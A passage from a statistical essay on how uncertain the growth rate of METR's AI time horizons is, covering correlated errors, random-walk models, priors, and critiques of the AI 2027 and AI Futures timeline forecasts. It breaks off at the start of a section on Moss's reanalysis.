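The differences between the release dates and their average add up to zero, so u drops out of the slope estimate. It also drops out of the residuals, because the fitted line moves up or down with it. The residual spread s therefore measures only the individual parts, and the usual standard error of the slope, s/√S, needs no correction. An analyst who used an effective sample size of 2.1 in the interval for the slope would have almost no degrees of freedom left and would wrongly conclude that the data contain no information about growth.

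Comparisons between two AI models benefit too, though less. With a correlation of 0.38, the standard error of the difference between two horizons is 21% smaller than with independent errors. This is consistent with a METR note in which one of the time horizon paper's main authors wrote that error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller" than those for single horizons.

### Errors that drift over time

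An error leaves the slope unchanged only if it affects all the AI models equally. In the example, METR's larger task suite lowered the horizons of all three AI models from 2023 and 2024 and raised those of all four from 2025, which made the line steeper. The errors were shared within each period but not across the whole series.

This can happen because AI models with similar horizons depend on the same few tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that allowing for the flat stretch of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes substantially changed the estimated horizons of six AI models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's original 95% intervals. Three of the example's AI models are in that range, all at its early end.

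Statisticians call errors serially correlated when each one resembles the one before. In the simplest case, the observations are equally spaced and the correlation is ρ between neighbours, ρ² between observations two steps apart, and so on. For the average of a long series,

effective n ≈ n · (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The same factor applies approximately to the slope of a long series, so the slope's standard error is about √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) times what the usual formula gives. When ρ is 0.5, it is about 1.7 times as large.

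*Accounting for Autocorrelation* applies such a correction to a temperature trend. Using the effective sample size raises the multiplier from 1.98, which is right for about a hundred observations or more, to 2.51, which is right for seven or eight. The corrected trend is 0.212 ± 0.146 °C per decade, still clearly above zero.

### Steady growth or a random walk

When deviations from the trend line are independent, each one affects only a single AI model. If GPT-4 was unusually good for its date, that doesn't affect how far its successors lie from the line. A random walk with drift instead assumes that growth has a steady average rate, the drift, and that every surprise is permanent because later AI models build on it. For instance, a better training method raises the starting point for all later models.

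In a random walk, the change in y between two releases averages the drift times the gap in years, and its variance is proportional to the gap. The best estimate of the drift uses only the first and last points, while the points between them help estimate the size of the random steps.

| | Independent deviations | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, b | Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / S | (yₙ − y₁) / (xₙ − x₁) |
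| Scatter | s = √(Σ(y − a − bx)² / (n − 2)) = 0.96 | σ = √(Σ[(Δy − bΔx)² / Δx] / (n − 2)) = 1.53 |
| Standard error of b | s / √S = 0.40 | σ / √(xₙ − x₁) = 0.93 |
| 95% interval (doublings per year) | 2.79 ± 1.02 | 2.41 ± 2.40 |
| Doubling time | 131 days (96 to 206) | 151 days (76 days to more than 50 years) |

Here Δx and Δy are the changes in date and in y from one AI model to the next. Both columns have five degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 2.57 for both.

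From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 6.51 times in 2.70 years, which gives the drift of 2.41 doublings per year. The lower limit on the drift is so close to zero that small changes in the data would push it below zero. A forecast would start from the last AI model instead of the trend line, and would reach 167 hours in mid-December 2027, nearly three months later than the trend line does. With drift at the upper limit, the date would be December 2026, and at the lower limit it would be centuries away. Random steps after November 2025 would add more uncertainty.

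The least-squares slope would still be a reasonable estimate if progress were a random walk. Its true standard error would be 0.97, slightly above the best estimate's 0.93. But the usual interval would be too narrow. For these seven dates, the usual formula would on average understate the standard error by a factor of about three, and a nominal 95% t interval would contain the true growth rate only a little over half the time.

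If the deviations are independent, each new AI model adds to S and makes the slope more precise, but in a random walk the standard error depends on the length of the period, however many AI models it contains. With hundreds of AI models from the same 2.70 years, analysts would know σ almost exactly and could use 1.96 as the multiplier. If σ equaled its present estimate, the 95% interval for the doubling time would still run from 86 to 623 days. Halving the standard error would take nearly eleven years of data.

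A pure random walk is probably too pessimistic, because it treats measurement noise as permanent progress. Tasks and attempts contribute a variance of 0.24, of which about 0.15 is specific to each AI model. A rough calculation that subtracts this part from the observed changes reduces the margin from 2.40 to about 1.8 doublings per year, which is still almost twice the margin for independent deviations.

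### Why seven points cannot tell them apart

The usual check is to correlate each residual with the next. In the example, this correlation is 0.14, so serial correlation seems to be only a minor problem. The formula above would then give an effective sample size of 5.3.

But this check is badly biased with so few points. The residuals from a fitted line must sum to zero and have no trend, so in a short series they tend to change sign even when the true errors do not. For the example's seven dates, the correlation would average −0.28 if the errors were independent and about zero if they followed a random walk. It varies by roughly 0.26 from sample to sample, so a value of 0.14 would not be very surprising in either case.

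The observed changes between AI models are about three to six times as probable under the random walk as under independent deviations, depending on how the analyst treats the unknown growth rate and scatter. This is weak evidence for the random walk. The residuals are large in 2023 and 2024, when releases were months apart, and small in 2025, when releases were closer together. A random walk predicts small changes over short gaps, but independent scatter that happened to shrink in 2025 would look the same.

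Estimating the correlation and correcting for it does not solve the problem. Park and Mitchell (1979), in *Estimating the autocorrelated error model with trended data*, simulated small samples in which each error depended partly on the previous one and the explanatory variable had a trend, as release dates do. Every method that had to estimate the correlation from the data seriously underestimated the standard errors.

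According to *To be or not to be valid in testing the significance*, restricted maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit correlated errors, fails to converge in small samples. Tests that use the differences between successive observations, as the random walk estimate does, have little power to detect a trend. The ordinary t test is valid for a trend when the correlation is mostly negative, but permanent advances and shared methods would make the correlation positive.

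The choice between the table's two columns therefore depends mainly on judgement about how AI progress works. An analyst who reports only 2.79 ± 1.02 has assumed that one AI model's deviation from the trend has no effect on the next model's.

### Two developers

Five of the seven AI models in the example come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. If each developer's AI models share errors, an analyst might redraw developers instead of AI models. With two developers, there are only four equally likely redraws: OpenAI twice, Anthropic twice, and one of each in either order. OpenAI's five AI models give a doubling time of 132 days, Anthropic's two give 113, and all seven give 131. The 95% percentile interval would be 113 to 132 days, far narrower than the t interval, although redrawing developers was meant to allow for more uncertainty.

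Treating the two developers' growth rates as two independent observations instead gives a very wide interval. Their average is 2.99 doublings per year, but with one degree of freedom the 95% t multiplier is 12.7, so the interval is 2.99 ± 3.01, which includes zero. The bootstrap redraws fail because two developers provide almost no information about how much developers vary. Simulations suggest that the bootstrap can be unreliable even with considerably more than two clusters.

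A more useful approach is to give each developer its own level but the same growth rate. Any constant advantage that OpenAI or Anthropic has on METR's tasks then cancels, just as an error shared by all seven does. The growth rate stays at 2.79, but the margin rises from 1.02 to 1.45, which gives a doubling time of 86 to 272 days. The margin rises because the growth rate is now estimated only from comparisons within a developer, and because estimating the extra level uses up a degree of freedom.

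This correction still treats the two developers as separate sources of evidence. But both moved to reasoning models, and an advance that reached both would shift their later AI models together. Fitting a separate level for each developer would not remove that shared shift.

### Adding AI models or benchmarks

Including AI models that were not at the frontier is one way to get more data points. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored below o3 but only 5% below the example's trend line. Adding it has very different effects under the two assumptions.

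| Deviations from the trend | Seven AI models | With Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.79 ± 1.02 | 2.79 ± 0.86 |
| Random walk | 2.41 ± 2.40 | 2.41 ± 2.42 |

Adding the new AI model shrinks the margin by 16% if the deviations are independent. If they follow a random walk, the margin grows slightly, just enough for the interval to include zero. This is because the model came out only five weeks after o3 and does not lengthen the period, while the small fall and steeper rise it adds to the data raise the estimate of σ.

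AI models far behind the frontier can help to estimate its growth rate only if their average lag stays constant. If developers release more small, cheap models over time, the average lag grows and the fitted slope becomes too low. METR left some models far behind the frontier out of its January re-estimates because they were unlikely to change the trend.

Analysts can also test the same AI models on more benchmarks, which reduces measurement error but doesn't add AI models. If perfect measurement removed all the task and attempt variance (0.24) from the example's scatter, the remaining scatter would still leave a margin of 0.88 for the growth rate, down from 1.02.

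*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the frontier on its combined scale grows by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That rate corresponds to a time-horizon doubling time of about five months. The interval extends about 20% on either side of the estimate, close to the 19% that Kwa and colleagues found for their original series with a single suite of tasks. The two intervals cover different periods and may include different sources of error, so they are only roughly comparable.

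Benchmarks in new fields add a different kind of information, about how widely a trend applies. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times ranging from about 3 months on practice problems for a mathematics competition to about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. No field showed slowing growth. Averaging such different rates would give a precise figure, but few forecasters want an average across fields.

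Benchmarks in similar fields can also speed up because of a shared cause. Epoch AI found most of the acceleration in programming and mathematics, and it points out that developers have targeted these fields, where computers can check answers automatically. Its three accelerating metrics are therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than three unrelated ones would be.

### Keeping only the record-setters

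Scores in a series of record-setting AI models can never fall. Leaving out the other AI models removes many of the low points and makes progress look smoother than it is across all releases. If each record is the highest of five independent scores from the same normal distribution, the standard deviation of the records is only 67% of that of individual scores. This smaller scatter applies to forecasts of the next record but not of the next release.

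Selection also makes the errors correlated. If an AI model's measured horizon is one doubling too high, the trend line in the example takes 131 days to catch up. Until then, an accurately scored AI model on the line does not set a record, and those that do are either unusually good or lucky too. A lucky score can therefore keep the series above the true frontier for several releases.

METR's choice of which AI models to test is an earlier round of selection. METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable AI models. It gives priority to evaluations used to assess risks from autonomous AI, and in May 2026 it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent AI models without a published horizon. *How to game the METR plot* overstates the selection when it says that METR adds AI models mainly when it expects them to push the frontier, since 16 of the 33 AI models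 in METR's original series did not set a record.

Selection biases the slope upward when the number of contenders grows. With a fixed number, the best noisy score is too high by the same amount on average, which raises the line without tilting it. The best of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. If the field grew from two to ten over the example's 2.70 years, and individual measurement noise was about 0.39 doublings, the estimated growth rate would be 0.14 doublings per year too high, or about 5%. Differences in real ability between contenders do not cause this bias, because if a larger field produces a better top AI model, the frontier has moved.

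If the record-setters' horizons owed much to luck, they would tend to fall when measured again on new tasks. In METR's January update, the example's seven horizons fell by 14% on average, but the four from 2025 all rose, so luck is unlikely to be the main reason for the average drop. This test is weak because more than two-thirds of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one, and a lucky result on a shared task could count both times. An analyst could avoid this problem by using one set of tasks to decide which AI models are on the frontier and a separate set to measure their horizons.

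## Bayesian regression with a prior on the growth rate

The seven-model example leaves the growth rate uncertain by a factor of about two, or more if deviations from the trend persist. Bayesian regression narrows this range by using information from outside the data. The analyst expresses that information as a prior for the growth rate, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give a posterior. With seven points, the prior can affect the answer more than the data do, so readers need to know how much of a forecast comes from the prior.

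### Precision weighting

Suppose the prior for the growth rate is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the least-squares estimate b has standard error SE. If the analyst treats the residual spread as known, the posterior is also normal:

posterior mean = w · m + (1 − w) · b, where w = (1/τ²) / (1/τ² + 1/SE²)

posterior standard deviation = 1 / √(1/τ² + 1/SE²)

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The prior's share of the total weight is w, so raising the prior mean by one doubling per year raises the posterior mean by w doublings per year.

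In the example, b is 2.79 doublings per year with a standard error of 0.40, so the data have a precision of 6.4. An obvious centre for the prior is METR's original seven-month doubling time, or 1.71 doublings per year. If its standard deviation is 0.3, the prior has a precision of 11.1 and supplies 64% of the weight:

0.636 · 1.714 + 0.364 · 2.793 = 2.11 doublings per year

That is a doubling time of 173 days. At that rate, the 8.31 doublings from the centre of the data to 167 hours take 3.9 years, so the milestone falls in September 2028. With a prior standard deviation of 1.0, the prior supplies only 14% of the weight, and the milestone falls in November 2027.

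| Prior standard deviation | Prior's share | Doubling time in days (95% credible interval) | Line reaches 167 hours (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 64% | 173 (142 to 223) | September 2028 (December 2027 to November 2029) |
| 0.6 | 30% | 148 (117 to 201) | February 2028 (May 2027 to May 2029) |
| 1.0 | 14% | 138 (108 to 190) | November 2027 (March 2027 to February 2029) |
| No prior | 0% | 131 (102 to 181) | September 2027 (January 2027 to December 2028) |

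The narrow prior contains as much information about the growth rate as twelve more AI models spread over the same period. It shrinks the interval for the growth rate by 40%, but the range of predicted dates stays about two years wide and moves almost a year later. The range doesn't narrow because the prior also lowers the estimated growth rate, and at a slower rate the same error shifts the predicted date by more.

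The table understates the uncertainty because it treats the residual spread as known. Using a t distribution for the data's contribution instead gives the prior more weight when it disagrees with the data. With the narrow prior, this raises the doubling time from 173 to about 183 days, with an interval of about 144 to 258 days, and moves the milestone to the end of November 2028. With the widest prior, the doubling time rises by only a day.

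The prior's weight also depends on how the analyst models deviations from the trend. If progress is a random walk, the data give 2.41 doublings per year with a standard error of 0.93. The narrow prior then has 91% of the weight and the widest has 46%, which gives doubling times of 205 and 175 days respectively.

Fitting fewer AI models has the same effect. For the four from 2025, whose Fieller interval ran to December 2036, the narrow prior supplies 79% of the weight and lengthens the doubling time from 120 days to 183. A prior that nearly rules out slow growth gives a finite range of dates however weak the data are, but when the data are weak, the latest date comes mostly from the prior.

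### Flat on which scale?

A prior that is flat for the doubling time, giving every value in a range the same probability, isn't flat for the growth rate. An analyst who chooses it to avoid taking sides still favors some growth rates over others.

A flat prior on doubling times from 3 to 12 months covers growth rates from 4 down to 1 doubling per year. It gives a probability of two-thirds to growth slower than two doublings per year, because two-thirds of the range lies above 6 months. A flat prior on growth rates from 1 to 4 doublings per year gives the same event a probability of one-third. In general, a flat prior on the doubling time gives the growth rate a density proportional to the inverse square of the rate, so a rate of 1.5 has four times the density of a rate of 3.

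In the example, the flat prior on the doubling time lengthens the estimate from 131 days to about 137. Although this prior looks neutral, it has nearly the same effect as the deliberate prior with a standard deviation of 1.0.

A lognormal prior, under which the logarithm is normally distributed, avoids the conflict. If the doubling time is lognormal, so is the growth rate, and the median of one converts exactly into the median of the other. The prior also rules out negative growth.

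### Where priors come from

Analysts usually base the prior on the long-run trend. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2019 on its first task suite, 162 to 223 days, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16 doublings per year. This standard deviation reflects only uncertainty about the average rate over six years. A prior for the recent rate also has to allow for differences between periods, which could easily be several times larger. An analyst who used METR's interval alone as the prior would give it 86% of the weight and get a doubling time of 183 days.

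Forecasters disagree about whether to centre the prior on the long-run rate. *METR Time Horizons* puts the old trend at 3.3-fold growth per year (1.7 doublings) and the new one at tenfold (3.3 doublings). It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers train AI models by rewarding successful attempts, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizable fraction of computing budgets. If so, a prior for the next few years should be centred between the two rates.

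Growth in computing power is a second source for the prior. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI finding that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. That matches METR's original doubling time for time horizons, but it gives the same prior only if each doubling of capacity produces one doubling of the time horizon. In the example, horizons doubled about 1.6 times per seven-month doubling of capacity. The analyst therefore needs a second prior, on the number of horizon doublings per doubling of capacity, and there is little data for that either.

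Other benchmarks offer a third prior. The combined scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* implies a time-horizon doubling time of about five months, with an interval of about 20% each way. This prior would carry 72% of the weight and give a posterior doubling time of 146 days. That weight is too high because it doesn't account for the uncertainty in converting one scale to the other. The prior and the data also draw on many of the same AI models, so an unusually good model could raise both.

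Expert judgement about the growth rate often already reflects the data being fitted. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that its author changed his mind partly because several AI models in a row exceeded his expectations. He cites a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months for METR's horizons in 2025. An analyst who used his opinion as a prior and then fitted METR's 2025 data would count those data twice.

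### Counting the same AI models twice

Bayes' rule assumes that the prior does not already include information from the data. If an analyst uses the example's own estimate, 2.79 with a standard error of 0.40, as the prior and combines it with the same seven AI models again, the estimate stays at 2.79 but the standard error falls to 0.28. The 95% interval for the doubling time narrows from 102–181 days to 109–163 days, even though no new data were added.

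A prior based on METR's long-run trend repeats part of this mistake. The current trend runs from 2019 to 2025, so it includes the recent frontier AI models that the analyst will use as data. Only the models released before 2023 are prior information, and METR's trend has just three: GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Averaging METR's published trends has the same problem, because they are nested. On the larger suite, the trends since 2019, 2023 and 2024 have growth rates of 1.86, 2.79 and 4.12 doublings per year. Their average is 2.92, a doubling time of 125 days. This average uses the AI models of 2024 and 2025 three times and the oldest ones once, so it does not combine three independent pieces of evidence.

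If the growth rate has been constant, the simplest way to avoid counting any AI model twice is to fit one line to all of them. An analyst who thinks the rate has changed can fit the older AI models separately and use their growth rate as the mean of the prior, with a standard deviation large enough to allow for the change. The data contain at most one or two such changes, which is too few to estimate that standard deviation.

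### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its supporting forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's two methods extrapolates METR's time horizons, using the horizon at 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%.

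| Quantity | Value in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes, with no uncertainty |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (80% range 2.5 to 9) |
| Probability that growth is steady | 45% (Lifland), 50% (Jurkovic) |
| Probability that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% (Lifland), 40% (Jurkovic) |
| Probability that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% (both) |
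| Time horizon needed | 10 years of work (Lifland), 1.5 months (Jurkovic) |

The simulation draws each uncertain quantity from its distribution and calculates a date. It uses the forecasters' stated distribution for the doubling time without updating it on data. The forecasters had looked at data when they chose that distribution, "weighing up" three trends with doubling times of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months. The first two are METR's trends since 2019 and since 2024, so both include the AI models of 2024 and early 2025. Here too, the average depends on whether it is taken over doubling times or growth rates. Averaging the three doubling times gives 4.3 months, close to the forecasters' median, while averaging the growth rates gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

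Their range is wide, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 50% in the growth rate. If an analyst had used it as a prior for the seven-model example, it would have supplied only about 7% of the weight. The assumed acceleration, by contrast, could move the result by years. With the median doubling time, and leaving out the simulation's other adjustments, reaching the required horizon from 15 minutes takes this long:

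| Growth | To 1.5 months of work | To 10 years of work | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about the required horizon by a factor of more than 80. That disagreement changes the forecast date by more than two years if growth is steady, but by eight months if growth accelerates. An accelerating curve therefore makes short forecasts look robust even when the required horizon is very uncertain. Both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this method. Their overall medians, which allowed for factors outside the simulation, were later, at 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

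### The dispute over the accelerating curve

The best-known critic is a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected that the simulation included no uncertainty about the 10% figure, one of its most influential quantities, and gave little reason for choosing it. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r less time, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

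T + T(1 − r) + T(1 − r)² + … = T / r

With T at 4.5 months and r at 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder, with the most likely date in 2026.

titotal also argued that the forecasters should have estimated the long-run growth rate instead of the current one. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, had many temporary fast and slow periods, and a forecaster who extrapolated one of them would have gone wrong.

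The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). With all the corrections, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Nine months of the delay came from fixing a bug, unrelated to the growth prior, in how the code calculated AI's speedup of AI research.

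In response to the nanosecond test, the forecasters said that an analyst who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. They think the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a less capable system should start further back on the same curve. This defence is reasonable, but it means that r and T are valid only for the starting point the forecasters had in mind.

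They kept the acceleration and said they should have given it a probability above 45%. Their main argument was that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build one with finite computing power and research, the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. They added that long projects mostly require general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so progress on one long task should carry over to others. They agreed with titotal that the recent speedup in METR's data was weak evidence for acceleration.

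Neither argument gives a figure for r or shows when the acceleration starts. Lifland tried to check the formula by rating the difficulty of doublings at various horizons before seeing what his ratings implied. By his ratings, the formula speeds up too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He expected the acceleration to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, far above the 15 minutes at which the simulation started it. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was as simple.

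Still, dropping the acceleration doesn't remove the prior, because a steady-growth forecast fixes r at zero, which is as strong an assumption as fixing it at 0.1. How much weight to give each shape is a separate problem from the prior on its growth rate.

Later data fit the forecasters' growth rate better than the long-run one. METR's November 2026 doubling time of about 3.6 months is somewhat shorter than the forecasters' median of 4.5 months and much shorter than the long-run figure of seven months. However, METR's figure is for 50% horizons on a new set of tasks, and it doesn't show that doubling times are getting steadily shorter.

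### The AI Futures Model

The same group published a successor, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. In this model, horizons grow with "effective compute", which combines training compute with software improvements, so their growth can slow when computing budgets grow more slowly. The milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers. The group now used a range of values for the acceleration, with each doubling of the horizon typically needing 8% less progress in effective compute than the last.

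*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes a small sensitivity check by one of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo. With his other settings unchanged, switching from accelerating to exponential growth delayed his forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Also using the recent doubling time of about four months brought the forecast forward to 2030, so the choice of growth rate changed the date by about as much as the choice of curve.

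Kokotajlo leaned towards a slower rate at the time. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning since 2024, and he argued that they could not keep expanding it at that pace once it made up most of their training. He expected growth to return towards its long-run average.

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the median doubling time in the group's growth prior from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. It cites METR's larger task suite, new AI models that continued the fast trend since 2024, and further analysis of existing data. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, although Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

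Solving the precision-weighting formula for the weights shows how much these forecasters implicitly trusted the new data. The old median was 2.18 doublings per year, and METR's trend since 2024 was 4.12. Kokotajlo moved 42% of the way from the old median to the new trend and Lifland moved 25%, which corresponds to weights of 58% and 75% on their old views. In a comment under the update, the AI Futures Project attributed the difference between them to how much weight each gave to a return to slower growth.

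In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR simplified the AI Futures Model to eight parameters, which leaves fewer priors to argue over. With this version, he forecast that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

Later in the year, the group stopped relying on time horizons alone. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the method had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and different opinions about acceleration lead to vastly different dates. The new forecast also extrapolates AI company revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI, gets the most weight.

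The uplift method needs its own growth prior. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 after a correction for an unusually strong AI model. At 3.5 months per doubling, the wait would be 15 months. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to two colleagues who believed that growth was slower.

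Kokotajlo found it reassuring that all three methods gave about the same date. The group says it mostly chose the settings without looking at the results, which is a good safeguard against tuning. But the same person chose the settings for all three methods, so a general sense that automation was near could have influenced each of them. Like nested trends, three forecasts with a shared prior are less informative than three independent forecasts. The group's later Q3.5 revision moved the forecasts earlier again.

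### METR's accidental prior

A prior can also enter a calculation by accident. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code for fitting success curves didn't simply look for the best fit. It maximised

C · (log-likelihood) − (slope)²

where C was 10 and the log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. Programmers call such a penalty regularisation, and many standard statistical packages apply one by default. The logarithm of a normal density centred on zero is a constant minus a multiple of the squared value, so subtracting the squared slope is the same as giving the slope a normal prior centred on zero. A slope of zero would mean that an AI model did equally well on tasks of one minute and one day. Nobody at METR believed that, and METR describes the penalty as a mistake.

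The prior made every success curve slightly too shallow. For a strong AI model, most of the suite's tasks are shorter than its horizon, so the data determine the upper part of the curve and the estimated 50% point depends on the slope. Suppose an AI model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take 70 minutes. With a slope of 0.595, its 50% horizon is 12 hours. With the same success rate at 70 minutes but a slope 10% shallower, the horizon is about 15.5 hours.

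The penalty made the trend steeper by raising recent 50% horizons and tending to lower those of older, weaker AI models. Removing it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If the example's four horizons from 2025 were all 20% lower, its doubling time would rise from 131 days to 139. The penalty, an unintended prior, could therefore have affected the growth rate about as much as the deliberate prior with a standard deviation of 1.0, but in the opposite direction.

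The code still contains the penalty but sets C to 100,000. This makes the prior's standard deviation 100 times as large, which is too wide to have a practical effect.

METR's follow-up suggests that the prior's centre was the problem. In one test, METR pulled the slopes towards their average across AI models instead of towards zero. It measured accuracy by leaving out each task family in turn and predicting the results on that family. A stronger pull gave better predictions, and the best version gave every AI model the same slope. That version also lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 8. A sensible prior on the slope can therefore change a horizon more than the mistaken one did.

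### Checking a prior

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with priors of different centres and widths, and publish the results next to the result without a prior. If the example's narrow prior were centred on a doubling time of four months instead of seven, the estimated milestone date would move from September 2028 to August 2027. With a wider prior, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the same change would move the date by only ten weeks.

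An analyst can also work backwards from a conclusion to the prior it requires. For the example's line not to reach 167 hours until after the end of 2028, a prior centred on a seven-month doubling time would need a standard deviation below 0.22. Its 95% range would exclude doubling times shorter than about 171 days. An analyst who uses this prior has nearly ruled out the data's 131-day doubling time before looking at the data, and can say so openly.

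Prior predictive simulation tests whether a prior makes sense before the data come in:

1. Draw a growth rate from the prior.
2. Generate seven horizons on the actual release dates, with a scatter of 0.96 doublings around a line with that growth rate.
3. Fit a line to them and record its growth rate and milestone date.
4. Repeat thousands of times and look for results that nobody would believe.

The widest prior in the table does badly on this test. It gives a 4% probability to a negative growth rate, which would mean that frontier AI models get worse over time. In about one draw in fifteen, the growth rate is so low that the line does not reach 167 hours until after 2066, if at all. These low rates are more likely a side effect of choosing a normal distribution than something the analyst believes is possible. A lognormal prior would remove the negative rates.

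The narrow prior has a different problem, which is that it makes the observed growth rate unlikely. In 95% of the data sets simulated from this prior, the fitted growth rate is between 0.74 and 2.69 doublings per year, and the observed rate of 2.79 is just outside that range. An estimate at least this far from the prior's centre would occur only 3% of the time, compared with 32% for the widest prior. The prior may therefore be too narrow, or growth may have changed since the period the prior was based on.

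When the prior and the data conflict like this, the precision-weighted average can be misleading. The posterior growth rate of 2.11 is 1.3 standard deviations above the prior mean and 1.7 standard errors below the estimate, so it fits neither source well. Yet the posterior standard deviation is 0.24, smaller than that of either source alone, because it depends only on the two precisions and would be the same if the sources agreed perfectly. A prior with thicker tails, such as a t distribution, lets the data dominate when the two are far apart. The analyst might do better to ask why they disagree, since a lasting acceleration and a temporary boost from reinforcement learning imply different growth rates after 2025.

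## Fitting task results and the trend in one Bayesian model

METR's two-stage method fits the trend line to the estimated horizons as if they were exact. The bootstrap accounts for some of the uncertainty in the horizons by repeating both stages on resampled tasks, but each refitted line still gives an imprecise estimate as much weight as a precise one. A joint model estimates task difficulty, each AI model's ability and the trend together, directly from the successes and failures.

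### The layers of a joint model

Joint models of this kind build on item response theory, which was developed for exams. A student's percentage score depends on which questions the exam includes, so the theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version for its capabilities index, with AI models in place of students and benchmarks in place of questions. The statistician Alexander Barry reports in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) that the Bayesian version gives the index better-justified uncertainty estimates.

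For time horizons, the questions are METR's tasks, and the analyst adds a trend in ability. A typical version has four layers:

1. AI model j completes task i with probability σ(λᵢ · (θⱼ − δᵢ)). Here θ is the AI model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and λ is the task's discrimination, which sets how sharply it separates strong AI models from weak ones.
2. A task's difficulty depends on its human time t, plus a deviation of its own: δᵢ = c + k · log₂ tᵢ + εᵢ.
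3. An AI model's ability depends on its release date x, plus a deviation of its own: θⱼ = m + q · xⱼ + ηⱼ.
4. Priors cover the constants c, k, m and q, the discriminations, and the spread of each kind of deviation.

Ability has no natural unit, but the human times provide one. An AI model's horizon is the task length whose average difficulty equals its ability. Each doubling of the horizon therefore takes k units of ability, and the growth rate is q/k doublings per year. The trend reaches a milestone L, measured in doublings, on the date

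x₀ = (c + kL − m) / q

Each posterior draw sets all these quantities at once and so gives one date. In draws where the long tasks are easier than their human times suggest, all the strong AI models have longer horizons, so the trend is steeper and the date is earlier.

METR's first stage uses a similar formula, but it gives each AI model its own slope and treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

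### How rough measurements lose weight

The weight of an AI model in the joint trend is approximately

1 / (ω² + eⱼ²)

where eⱼ is the standard error of its measured horizon and ω is the spread of true abilities around the line, both in doublings. In the seven-model example, the residual variance is 0.92 and measurement accounts for about 0.24 of it, which leaves 0.68 for ω². The standard errors range from 0.4 to 0.6, so the best-measured AI model gets only about a quarter more weight than the worst-measured one.

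Weighting matters more for AI models near the limit of the task suite. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of 0.93 doublings, so the model gets about 60% of the weight of an average AI model in the example. Adding it shortens the doubling time from 131 days to 127 with this reduced weight, or to 125 with equal weight.

The trend also affects the estimates of individual horizons. The example's line predicts 7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while the measured horizon is 12 hours. A joint model with these variances would estimate about 9 hours, because it gives the trend a lot of weight when the measurement is this imprecise. Horizons from a joint model therefore lie closer to the assumed curve than the raw estimates do, so a chart of them isn't evidence that the curve is right.

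### Moss's reanalysis

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a joint model to the results on METR's larger task suite. The latest AI model included was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. He found that difficulty varies widely among tasks of the same length, and estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI models as an average task 4.7 times as long.

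He tried four shapes for the trend in ability:

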